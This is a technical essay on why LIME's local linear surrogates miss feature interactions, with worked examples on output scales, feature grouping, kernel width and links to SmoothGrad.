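# LIME and interaction effects: what a local linear surrogate can and cannot show

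## What LIME computes and what counts as an interaction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It outputs a short list of features, each with a signed number. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the list shows sneezing and headache counting towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge about flu and decide whether to rely on the prediction.

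LIME only feeds inputs to a model and reads the outputs, so the same procedure works on a random forest and a neural network. Below, f is this black-box model, and the instance, ξ, is the one input whose prediction needs explaining.

LIME is still widely used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing the original by January 2025, though citations overstate use. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, collected 150 business papers that ran LIME or its main rival, SHAP. Of these, 14% used LIME and 91% used SHAP, which is based on Shapley values (averages of a feature's added effect over all orders of switching features on). LIME also appears in guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025)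 summarises that guidance, under which deploying a complex AI system could depend on running tools such as Shapley values or LIME alongside it, "with recognition of the limitations of such techniques".

One of those limitations arises because a LIME explanation is a weighted sum with one number per feature, while the output of many models depends on combinations of features.

### From one prediction to a list of coefficients

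The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose interpretable features, written z₁, z₂ and so on. These are simplified inputs that a person can read, usually on/off marks. A text classifier may run on word embeddings (long numeric vectors that stand for words), while z records only which words are present. For the instance itself every mark is on.
2. Draw perturbed samples by switching some of the marks off at random.
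3. Rebuild a full input from each set of marks, give it to f and record the output. For a classifier this is usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each sample a weight according to its closeness to the instance. The function that does this is the kernel.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted samples. This is the local surrogate.
6. Show the user the largest coefficients. Each coefficient is the attribution of its feature.

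LIME's versions for text, images and tables differ mostly in the first two steps. For text, LIME deletes words. For images, it greys out superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For tables, it draws new values for each column and, by default, marks a column as "on" when the new value falls in the same range as the instance's value.

Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives an easy case for the text version of the method. A decision tree classifies YouTube comments as spam or legitimate, and the instance is the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". Molnar prints five shortened variants. The predicted probability of spam is 0.99 in the two that keep the word "channel!" and 0.17 in the three that drop it, regardless of which other words remain. A linear model that starts at 0.17 and adds 0.82 when "channel!" is present reproduces all five outputs exactly, and LIME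 puts the weight on that word.

In general the fit is a weighted least-squares problem. LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(x) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The sum runs over the perturbed samples. For each one, z is the set of marks and x is the full input that LIME rebuilds from them, so f(x) is the black box's output and g(z) is the surrogate's. The coefficients w₁, w₂, … are the attributions, and the intercept w₀ is the surrogate's output when every mark is off. Because the gap between f(x) and g(z) is squared, one large error adds more to the sum than several small errors with the same total.

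The factor π(z) is the kernel weight, usually exp(−D²/ν²), where D is the distance between the sample and the instance and ν is the kernel width (σ in the 2016 paper). A sample identical to the instance has weight 1. When ν is small, the weight falls so fast with distance that only close samples count, but distant samples count nearly as much when ν is large. The sampling scheme and the kernel together determine the neighbourhood, which is the distribution of samples on which the surrogate has to approximate the model well.

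Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite when more than K coefficients are nonzero, so an explanation can use at most K features. Solving the optimization problem exactly is intractable, so they first pick K features with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes coefficients to exactly zero, and then compute those features' coefficients by least squares. According to the LIME package's documentation, the current software instead uses ridge regression by default, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. A separate step selects the features, and the user sets how many. If the number is six or fewer, the software adds them one at a time. Otherwise, it fits a model on all the features and keeps those with the highest weights.

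How well the surrogate imitates f on the weighted samples is its local fidelity. The usual measure is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · [f(x) − g(z)]² / Σ π(z) · [f(x) − f̄]²

where f̄ is the weighted mean of the black box's outputs. The numerator adds up the squared residuals, a residual being what remains of f on a sample after subtracting the surrogate's prediction. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than a constant. The LIME package returns this score with the coefficients. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library with an implementation of LIME, is blunt about its use: if the quality of the fit is low, nobody should trust the explanation.

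### Main effects, interactions and the second difference

The surrogate g is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of single features. Each feature's contribution, called its main effect, does not depend on the other features. An interaction is any part of f that cannot be written as such a sum. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) counts two inputs as interacting if the effect on f of changing one depends on the value of the other. The statistical review *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) uses the same criterion, that separate effects do not combine additively, and adds that an interaction on one scale of measurement may disappear on another.

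With on/off features the test takes four queries. Switch both features on, then only the first, then only the second, then neither, and hold everything else fixed. The second difference is

f(both on) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

The second difference compares the effect of the first feature when the second is on with its effect when the second is off. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) interpret this geometrically. If the four outputs are plotted as heights above the corners of a rectangle, the second difference is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four points, and its size measures how far the points depart from a plane.

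Suppose a machine fails only if both its generator and its backup generator have failed. *Getting explainability right part 2*, a post on Faculty's company blog, uses a version of this example to argue against LIME. Let z₁ = 1 mean that the generator has failed, z₂ = 1 that the backup has failed, and f = 1 that the machine fails. The second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Fitting a linear surrogate by least squares, with equal weight on the four states, gives g = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂.

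| Generator failed | Backup failed | f | Surrogate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

Faculty concludes that a linear approximation misses the interaction and so underestimates the impact of both generators, which is about half right. An attribution of 0.5 to each generator is too low when both have failed, because repairing either one takes f from 1 to 0, and too high when neither has failed, because breaking one changes nothing. The linear fit represents part of the joint effect as two separate main effects that f does not have, and leaves the rest in the residuals. Its R² is two thirds, which would not alarm many users. Weighting the four states differently would change the coefficients and R².

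The size of an interaction can also depend on features outside the pair. Suppose a fault in a third component stops the machine by itself with probability 0.3, and f is now the probability of failure. With that fault present, f is 1 if both generators are down and 0.3 in the other three states, so the second difference falls from 1 to 0.7. If the third fault always stopped the machine, the second difference would be zero whenever that fault was present, although the two generators would still interact whenever the third component worked. A second difference of zero from four queries therefore rules out an interaction only at the feature values used in those queries.

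*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) defines an interaction as the variance that main effects cannot explain. It shows that, on this definition, AND and OR are both the exclusive OR (true when exactly one input is true) modified by main effects. This is consistent with their second differences, which are 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for exclusive OR. When LIME fits a linear model to AND ("both are needed") and to OR ("either is enough"), the residuals have the same pattern with the signs reversed. With equal weights, both fits also have the same two coefficients of 0.5 and differ only in the intercept, which few people look at.

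All of this describes f, not the world. A model can respond jointly to two inputs that don't interact in the world, or miss an interaction that exists there. Ragodos and colleagues found that 42% of the papers they examined used LIME or SHAP output to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model.

### Curvature of one input is a different problem

People often say that LIME struggles with "non-linear" models, a term that covers models both with and without interactions. The function x₁² is non-linear but contains no interaction, since moving x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3 whatever the other inputs are. The function x₁·x₂ does contain one, since the same move adds x₂. Friedman builds a test function that includes both 7x₃², which he classes as a purely additive dependence, and 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2), an interaction among three variables.

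Curvature and interaction mislead readers in different ways. For x₁² at x₁ = 3, a surrogate fitted very close to that point has a slope of 6, while a step to 4 raises the output by 7. The attribution goes to the right feature, but its size is somewhat off. The error can be large. If the samples are spread evenly around x₁ = 0, the slope is zero, and a feature that drives the output looks irrelevant. But the main effect can be recovered by changing only how that feature is represented, either by giving the surrogate x₁² as an input or by cutting x₁ into ranges.

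For the function x₁·x₂, a surrogate fitted very close to the point (3, 2) has coefficients 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Raising x₁ alone by one adds 2, as the surrogate predicts. Raising both inputs by one adds 6, but the surrogate predicts 5, because the extra 1 comes from changing both together. The coefficient 2 is also just the current value of x₂, so if x₂ were −2 and x₁ were unchanged, the effect of x₁ would have the opposite sign. No separate recoding of x₁ and x₂ can fix this, because a sum of recoded single inputs is still additive.

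The two problems can also come from one simple operation. Many neural networks use the function max(0, x₁ + x₂), which adds two inputs and replaces any negative sum with 0. Tsang and colleagues give it as an example of an interaction. If each input is either −1 or 1, the four outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which is the same pattern as the generator example on a different scale.

For on/off features curvature drops out altogether. A feature with two values has two outputs to match, and a straight line passes through any two points. In the text and image versions of LIME, then, a surrogate that uses all the features and still fits badly is failing because of interactions. (A poor fit can also come from the cap on the number of features, or from the ridge penalty.)

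In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when f is highly nonlinear even close to the instance, "there may not be a faithful explanation". They do not separate curvature from interaction. They propose estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing the estimate to the user. They suggest that the same estimate could guide a choice among several families of surrogate, but leave that to future work because linear explanations did quite well in their experiments.

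*Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations*, in the documentation for the InterpretML toolkit, says that by focusing on a narrow enough region, "even simple linear models can provide good approximations". This is sound for smooth functions of numeric inputs, but less reassuring for text, where the smallest possible step is removing a whole word.

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend LIME for explaining why a patient received a particular prediction. They trained a random forest on 1,189 heart-disease records with 11 features and explained its low risk estimate for one person, Patient 22. LIME gave +0.19 to a flat ST slope (a reading from the electrocardiogram), −0.13 to the absence of angina during exercise and −0.02 to the type of chest pain.

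The primer warns that LIME may misrepresent models with highly non-linear decision boundaries, and its other plots suggest that this forest has interactions. For each patient, the authors traced the predicted risk while varying one feature and holding the rest fixed. An additive model would give parallel lines. For "oldpeak", a measure of ST depression that also appears in Patient 22's explanation, the lines diverge and cross, so the feature's effect depends on the patient, which a list of five signed numbers would not show.

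## Choosing features and an output scale: what a linear surrogate can express

A list of signed weights, one per feature, can describe a model exactly only if the model is a weighted sum of those features. Whether it is depends partly on what counts as a feature and which scale is used for the model's output. Both are chosen before sampling, and LIME has defaults that the user can override.

### The surrogate is the nearest weighted sum

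If the neighbourhood is fixed and LIME draws so many samples that chance plays no part, least squares gives the weighted sum w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … with the smallest average squared distance from f. Geometrically, every possible function on the neighbourhood is a point in a large space, and the weighted sums form a flat surface in that space. The function f usually lies off this surface, and the surrogate is its projection, the point on the surface directly below f. The residual is the drop from f to that point.

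The linear fit is a perpendicular projection, so its residual averages zero over the neighbourhood and has zero correlation with every feature. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) derive this for linear regression in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, without assuming that the true relationship is linear. They split an outcome into a linear part, a "nonlinearity" and noise. Most black-box models always return the same output for the same input, so LIME usually has no noise term. Leaving aside the ridge penalty and any cap on the number of features, the whole residual is then nonlinearity, which here includes interactions.

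In the two-generator example, the four residuals were +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. They average zero over the two states in which the main generator has failed and over the two in which it works. The same holds for the backup. A plot of the average residual against either feature alone would be a flat line at zero, because the pattern appears only when both features vary together.

### Why the coefficients cannot identify an interaction

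Take a family of models that differ in a single number, c:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + c(x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two inputs over the weighted samples, and the inputs vary independently. There is no interaction when c = 0, and it gets stronger as c moves away from zero. Both of the surrogate's slopes are exactly 1 for every c.

The product term could change the slope of x₁ only by covarying with x₁. Their covariance is the average of (x₁ − m₁)²(x₂ − m₂). Because the inputs are independent, this equals the variance of x₁ times the average of x₂ − m₂, which is zero. The same holds for x₂. The product term is therefore orthogonal to every linear function of the inputs, and the projection drops all of it.

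If each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, both averages are zero and the outputs are easy to list.

| c | f(1, 1) | f(1, −1) | f(−1, 1) | f(−1, −1) | Slopes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 7 | −5 | −5 | 3 | 1, 1 | 0.07 |

When c is 5, moving x₁ from −1 to 1 raises f by 12 if x₂ is 1 and lowers it by 8 if x₂ is −1. The attribution of 1 per unit is the average of these two slopes, +6 and −4, and matches neither. R² falls as the interaction grows, so a user who looks at it can tell that the surrogate is missing something. But R² is the same for c = 1 and c = −1 (AND and OR on a different scale), and with more than two features, a user couldn't tell from R² which of them interact.

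Drawing more samples doesn't make the interaction show up in the slopes. In a finite sample the slopes vary from run to run, and Buja and colleagues show that this happens even without noise if the true function is nonlinear, because two random sets of points on the same curve have different best-fitting lines. In the example above, the typical error of a slope is about |c|/√N for N samples, or 0.07 when c is 5 and N is 5,000. More samples shrink that error towards zero, but the slopes still settle on 1 and 1 because the quantity LIME estimates doesn't include the interaction.

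With more features, the coefficients leave out far more. Each word in a sentence of ten different words can be kept or deleted, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and a black-box model can give each version its own output. The surrogate summarises these outputs in 11 numbers, ten coefficients and an intercept. That leaves 1,013 independent ways to change the model's outputs without changing any of the 11 numbers.

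Changing the neighbourhood changes the surrogate's slopes for a given f if and only if f is nonlinear. Moving the centre of the samples away from (m₁, m₂) would add part of the product term to those slopes.

### How the choice of features moves the boundary

The surrogate can reproduce f exactly only if f is additive and linear in the interpretable features over the samples. This rules out curvature and interactions for numeric features, but only interactions for on/off features.

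Both conditions apply to the interpretable features, not the model's own inputs, so redefining the features can change whether the conditions hold. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". None of LIME's on/off patches represents the tone of the whole picture, so no coefficients on them can explain the classification.

Negation shows how a different choice can help. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "not" and "bad", whose joint contribution to sentiment is almost always positive. Suppose a model predicts that a review is positive with probability 0.8 when it contains both words, 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.5 with neither. The second difference is 0.8. With equal weights on the four versions, a linear surrogate has an R² of only 0.36. It gives "not" an attribution of 0.3 and "bad"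 zero, because "bad" raises the output by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent.

If "not bad" is a single feature, LIME keeps or deletes the two words together. The only outputs are 0.8 with the phrase and 0.5 without it, and an attribution of 0.3 to the phrase reproduces both. The model still contains the interaction between "not" and "bad", but LIME no longer draws the samples that would expose it, because they contain one word without the other. An interaction between the phrase and a third word would still end up in the residual.

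In image explanations, a superpixel covers many pixels, and whatever the model computes jointly from those pixels stays inside one feature. If a superpixel boundary runs through the middle of an eye, the two halves may matter only together, which creates an interaction between two features that a single superpixel would have contained. Larger superpixels avoid more of these splits but locate the evidence less precisely. If the whole image is one feature, the fit is always perfect and the explanation is useless. R² is therefore a poor way to compare explanations that use different features, since coarser features can raise it just by leaving the surrogate less to fit.

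*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves results about how much grouping features can achieve. It studies neural networks that build a prediction as a sum of contributions, but its error measure applies to any list of attributions. For each subset of features, the measure takes the gap between how much the true function changes when those features are switched on, starting from none, and the sum of their attributions. The total error is the sum of these gaps over all subsets. For a function that is a sum of two products sharing some features, the paper derives a lower bound on the total error that holds for any list of single-feature attributions. The bounds it computes grow exponentially with the number of features.

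That sounds worse than it is, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. With 12 features and two products that each use eight of them and share four, setting every attribution to zero gives a total error of only 32 over 4,096 subsets. But the errors all occur in subsets with at least eight features on, which is a problem because LIME explains an instance with all 12 on.

A polynomial with m product terms needs at most m groups for zero error if the groups match the terms, as You and colleagues prove. For z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and each contributes 1 when all its members are on. Unlike words merged into a phrase, these groups overlap and their features still switch on and off separately, so each group works like a product term added to the surrogate. With either approach, someone has to find out which features belong together.

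### Interactions depend on the output scale

The function x₁·x₂ contains an interaction that no recoding of the separate inputs can remove, as long as the output stays as it is. But if both inputs are positive, taking logs gives

log f = log x₁ + log x₂

which is additive and linear in the logged inputs. A surrogate fitted to log f, with log x₁ and log x₂ as its features, has slopes 1 and 1 and no residual in any neighbourhood. The slopes now refer to proportions: a 1% rise in either input raises f by 1%. The inputs need the logs as well as the output, since log f is additive but still curved in x₁ and x₂ themselves.

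For classifiers, the usual alternative to probability is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. Logistic regression adds up its terms on this scale and then converts the total into a probability. For example, a model with log-odds −4 + 2z₁ + 2z₂ has no product term, so each feature adds 2 whether or not the other is on. The table gives this model's output on three scales.

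| Scale | Neither on | One on | Both on | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.5 | +0.28 |
| Log of probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The same model therefore has no interaction, a positive interaction or a negative one, depending on the scale. *Non-significant p-values?*, a paper on logistic regression, points out that converting back to probabilities introduces an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the coefficient of a product term in a logistic model measures interaction on the scale of odds ratios, and that a zero coefficient doesn't imply zero interaction on the probability scale.

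If LIME explains the probabilities with equal weight on the four states, each feature gets an attribution of 0.24 and R² is 0.86. The surrogate also predicts a probability of −0.05 when both features are off. If LIME explains the log-odds instead, each attribution is 2 and the fit is perfect.

Sometimes no output scale removes the interactions. In the sentiment example, "not" raises the output from 0.1 to 0.8 when "bad" is present and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 when "bad" is absent. Any transformation that keeps larger outputs larger also keeps these two effects opposite in sign, so it can't make them equal. The *Annual Research Review* on early markers of neurodevelopmental disorders makes the same exception when it warns that a change of scale can reverse the direction of an interaction, unless a factor raises risk in one group and lowers it in another.

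According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other either when measured as a difference or when measured as a ratio. Suppose the risk is a with neither factor, a + d₁ with only the first, a + d₂ with only the second, and a + d₁ + d₂ with both, so that the differences add. For the ratios to multiply as well, a(a + d₁ + d₂) must equal (a + d₁)(a + d₂), which requires d₁d₂ = 0, meaning that at least one factor has no effect. A claim that two features interact in a model therefore needs to specify the scale.

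### Which scale suits which question

Probability is the natural scale for someone who will act on the risk. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes two people who both receive the coefficient 1.61, which means that one more unit of a feature multiplies the odds by 5. Their probabilities change by different amounts, and their outcomes differ. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises a risk of 0.20 to 0.56 but a risk of 0.02 only to 0.09, and few readers can do that conversion in their heads. Epidemiologists make a similar argument for measuring interactions as differences in risk. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* reports that guidelines suggest giving both the additive and multiplicative scales, but that the additive scale is better for deciding who should get a treatment, because it counts the cases the treatment would prevent.

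Log-odds are the better scale for explaining how the model combines its evidence. If a classifier adds up evidence and converts the total to a probability only at the end, attributions on the log-odds scale recover the amounts it added. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) shows that in such a model, a feature's effect on the log-odds does not depend on the values of the other features. The paper also warns that if the true log-odds contain an interaction, the single-feature terms may misleadingly absorb part of it.

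The log-odds scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. The gap between 0.001 and 0.0001 is larger on this scale than the gap between 0.5 and 0.9, so a surrogate may be fitted mostly to differences that don't matter in practice. The log-odds are also infinite when a model, such as a random forest, outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

LIME usually explains the class probability, but some methods explain a different output. For multi-class problems, Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defines f as the score before it is converted to a probability. When LIME and another method disagree about a prediction, it's worth first checking whether they explain the same quantity.

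### What the coefficients reveal about other inputs

Even with sensible features and a sensible scale, a reader may want to know what the attributions imply about inputs other than the instance. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this question in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider a class of functions to which f might belong. The prediction at the instance rules out some of these functions, and the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if the set of functions left after it is strictly less complex than the set left after the prediction alone. They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 at random points. An explanation can rule out many functions and still fail this test if the remaining ones can behave in any way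 away from the instance.

They treat LIME as an approximation of the gradient (the slopes of f at the instance) and analyse the exact gradient. If the reader knows that f is linear, the gradient and one prediction determine f completely. If the reader knows only that f is differentiable, the gradient is not informative. The same is true for polynomials of arbitrary degree, even though they are very smooth, because some polynomial can match any labels at the random points and still have the required gradient at the instance.

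The explanation becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast the slopes can change. For polynomials, capping the degree and the size of the coefficients is enough. Capping the slopes alone is not enough, but it is if the explanation also bounds how much they vary within a stated radius of the instance.

In the models with the parameter c, the gradient at (m₁, m₂) is (1, 1) for every c, but raising both inputs by one from there changes f by 2 + c. Without a limit on c, that change could take any value. If the developer can guarantee that c lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the change lies between 1.9 and 2.1.

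Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are hard to justify for auditing or regulation unless the developer supplies such a guarantee. The mathematics supports a somewhat weaker claim, because a trained model is not an arbitrary polynomial and the analysis shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is. They leave open which limits hold for real models and how much an explanation would then reveal. They expect, but do not prove, that many of the results extend to slopes averaged over a small neighbourhood, and LIME's neighbourhoods are often not small.

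One might object that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, so nobody should use it to reconstruct f. Günther and colleagues answer that all practical methods query f away from the instance, so an explanation inevitably depends on f's behaviour there and restricts what that behaviour can be. This is a reasonable basis for judging an algorithm, but it doesn't make a local slope or LIME's coefficients wrong, however strong the interaction is. For x₁·x₂ at the point (3, 2), the slope of 2 correctly gives how fast the output rises as x₁ starts to increase with x₂ held at 2. LIME's coefficients correctly give the weighted sum that comes closest to f on the chosen neighbourhood.

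The mistake is using these answers for a different question. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, plot a curve where treating the slope as the effect of a one-unit step gives an error almost as large as the true change. They recommend the forward difference instead, which means changing the input by a stated step, querying the model again and subtracting the original prediction from the new one. This gives the exact change in prediction for any model, and it also works when several inputs change at once.

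A user who has one change in mind can therefore query the model directly. LIME is more useful for summarising many possible changes in a few numbers, and those numbers depend on which changes the neighbourhood includes.

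## Choosing the neighbourhood for numeric inputs

A neighbourhood of numeric inputs has a centre and a spread. If a model multiplies two inputs, the centre determines the slopes that LIME reports, and the spread determines how much of the model the linear surrogate leaves out. Users set only the kernel width, which is meant to control the spread but usually moves the centre too. The results below apply when the surrogate is fitted to the numbers themselves, not to the default on/off indicators for ranges of values.

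### The linear fit to a product

Take f = x₁·x₂, and suppose the two inputs vary independently over the weighted samples, with means m₁ and m₂ and variances s₁² and s₂². Write each input as its mean plus a deviation, x₁ = m₁ + u₁ and x₂ = m₂ + u₂. Multiplying out gives

x₁x₂ = m₁m₂ + m₂u₁ + m₁u₂ + u₁u₂

The first three terms are linear. The last is uncorrelated with both inputs, for the same reason as the product term in the family of models with parameter c. Least squares therefore keeps the linear terms and drops u₁u₂. The slopes are (m₂, m₁), the residual variance is s₁²s₂², and

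R² = (m₂²s₁² + m₁²s₂²) / (m₂²s₁² + m₁²s₂² + s₁²s₂²)

Dividing by s₁²s₂² simplifies R² to A/(1 + A), where A = (m₁/s₁)² + (m₂/s₂)². The fit is good when the centre lies many standard deviations from zero in at least one input. With both standard deviations equal to 1, R² is 0.93 at the centre (2, 3) and 0 at the centre (0, 0), where both slopes are zero.

The interaction is equally strong in both places, because the extra 1 from raising both inputs together doesn't depend on where you start. A high R² means only that the joint term is small compared with the linear terms in that neighbourhood.

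It is reasonable to assume that the inputs in LIME's own samples are independent, because LIME draws each numeric column separately. Weighting the samples with a Gaussian kernel keeps the inputs independent, since the kernel is a product of one factor per input. But separate draws can produce combinations that never occur in real data. The lecture slides *LIME Pitfalls* suggest fitting the surrogate to training data instead, which works only if there are enough data near the instance. Real inputs are also usually dependent, in which case the slopes can include part of the product term's effect.

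The leak depends on third moments, which are averages of products of three deviations, here u₁²u₂ and u₁u₂². These can be nonzero when the inputs are both dependent and skewed. For correlated Gaussian inputs, they are zero by symmetry, so the slopes are still (m₂, m₁). They are also zero for independent inputs, even skewed ones, although skew in x₁ is enough to change the slope for a curved term such as x₁². Suppose each deviation is the sum of a shared exponential component, with variance 1 and third moment 2, and separate noise with variance 1. Both third moments are then 2, and solving the least-squares equations adds 2/3 to each slope. At the centre (0, 0), LIME's slopes would be 0.67 for both inputs instead of zero.

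### How the kernel width moves the centre

LIME usually draws numeric samples from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, with mean μ and standard deviation σ for each input. The kernel multiplies this bell curve by another one, centred on the instance ξ. The product is again a bell curve, with mean and variance

m = (ν²μ + σ²ξ)/(ν² + σ²) and s² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²)

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) uses this effective mean to analyse LIME. It writes the kernel as exp(−D²/2ν²), with a 2 that the original LIME paper leaves out, so its width of 1 is a width of √2 in the original notation. Other papers use yet another convention, so it's worth checking the formula before copying a width.

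When the kernel is narrow, the centre m is close to the instance. As the kernel widens, m moves towards the mean of the training data. The table shows the effect on x₁·x₂ with σ = 1 for two combinations of data and instance.

| Width ν | Slopes for μ = (0, 0), ξ = (2, 3) | R² | Slopes for μ = (−2, −2), ξ = (1, 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3, 2 | near 1 | 1, 1 | near 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4, 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.62 |
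| 0.71 | 2, 1.33 | 0.95 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5, 1 | 0.87 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.39 | −1.4, −1.4 | 0.83 |
| very wide | 0, 0 | 0 | −2, −2 | 0.89 |

For the instance (2, 3), raising x₁ by one adds 3 to the output. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gives a slope of only 1.5, with an R² that would satisfy many users. For the instance (1, 1), both slopes change sign at ν² = 1/2. With a wider kernel, LIME's slopes are negative, even though raising either input at the instance raises the output. These slopes are correct for the centre of the neighbourhood, where both inputs are negative, but not for the instance.

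R² doesn't reveal this error. In the very wide neighbourhood, R² is 0.89, but the surrogate predicts −8 at the instance, where f is 1. In general, the surrogate misses f(ξ) by (ξ₁ − m₁)(ξ₂ − m₂), so comparing the two predictions at the instance is an easy check. A gap can also come from leaving out features. In a credit example in *LIME Pitfalls*, a random forest predicts 0.143 and a linear model with three features predicts 0.283.

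The simplest remedy is to sample around the instance, which makes m equal to ξ at every width. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, see arguments for both choices of centre but prefer this one because the kernel gives very little weight to distant samples. For x₁·x₂, the slopes are then (3, 2) and (1, 1) in the two examples, however wide the kernel. Constant slopes across widths therefore don't rule out an interaction. In these examples, only R² would fall as the kernel widened.

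### The slope as an average gradient

If the weighted samples are Gaussian and f has no jumps, LIME's slopes equal the average gradient of f over the samples. For example, the gradient of x₁·x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which averages to the slopes (m₂, m₁).

The reason is Stein's lemma, which is easiest to see with one input. A Gaussian density φ with mean m and variance s² has the derivative φ′(x) = −(x − m)φ(x)/s². Integrating by parts shows that the average of (x − m)f(x), which is the covariance of x and f(x), equals s² times the average of f′(x). The least-squares slope is this covariance divided by s², so it equals the average of f′(x). The same argument works for several inputs, including correlated ones.

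A slope therefore averages the effect of one input over the values of the others in the neighbourhood. If the samples are centred on the instance, this average equals the gradient there for x₁·x₂, but not for every function. For x₁·x₂², the slope for x₁ is the average of x₂², which is ξ₂² + s₂². If ξ₂ = 0, a small change in x₁ has no effect on the output, but LIME's slope for x₁ is s₂², which grows as the neighbourhood widens.

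*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to link LIME to SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad explains a prediction by averaging the model's gradients over many noisy copies of the input, so, unlike LIME, it needs access to those gradients. The paper analyses a simplified LIME that draws Gaussian samples around the instance and fits an ordinary linear regression, with no binning, kernel or penalty. This version of LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected output when both sample from the same Gaussian distribution.

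Agarwal and colleagues tested this on small neural networks trained on simulated data, records of 10,503 Polish companies and 12,330 online shopping sessions. The two methods' explanations grew closer with more samples, and about 100 samples were enough for close agreement. They also prove a limit on how fast the expected explanation can change from one instance to the next. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest gradient divided by σ, so narrower neighbourhoods allow larger differences between the explanations of similar instances.

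The equivalence between LIME and SmoothGrad doesn't extend to random forests. A forest's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad would return zeros. LIME's regression does pick up the jumps. For one jump of height h, the slope is h times the density of the weighted samples at the jump. If the jump has height 1 and lies 0.5 away from an instance at the centre of the samples, the slope is practically zero when the weighted samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.48 when it is 0.5, and 0.19 when it is 2. LIME could report any of these slopes as the attribution, and none of them approximates an underlying gradient.

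### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad, all approximate the black box with a linear function but differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. These differences may be one reason the methods disagree about the same prediction, and they lead to what the paper calls a no-free-lunch theorem.

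Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any permitted surrogate can achieve over the whole input space. If f is itself a permitted surrogate, d is zero. Otherwise, by the theorem, however well an explanation of an instance fits its own neighbourhood, the same instance has another neighbourhood in which the explanation's worst error is at least d.

To prove this, we take the input where the explanation's error is largest over the whole space and draw a straight line to it from the instance. The new neighbourhood consists of points spread evenly along that line. The explanation's worst error in this neighbourhood is therefore its worst error over the whole space, which is at least d because, by definition, no permitted surrogate has a lower one.

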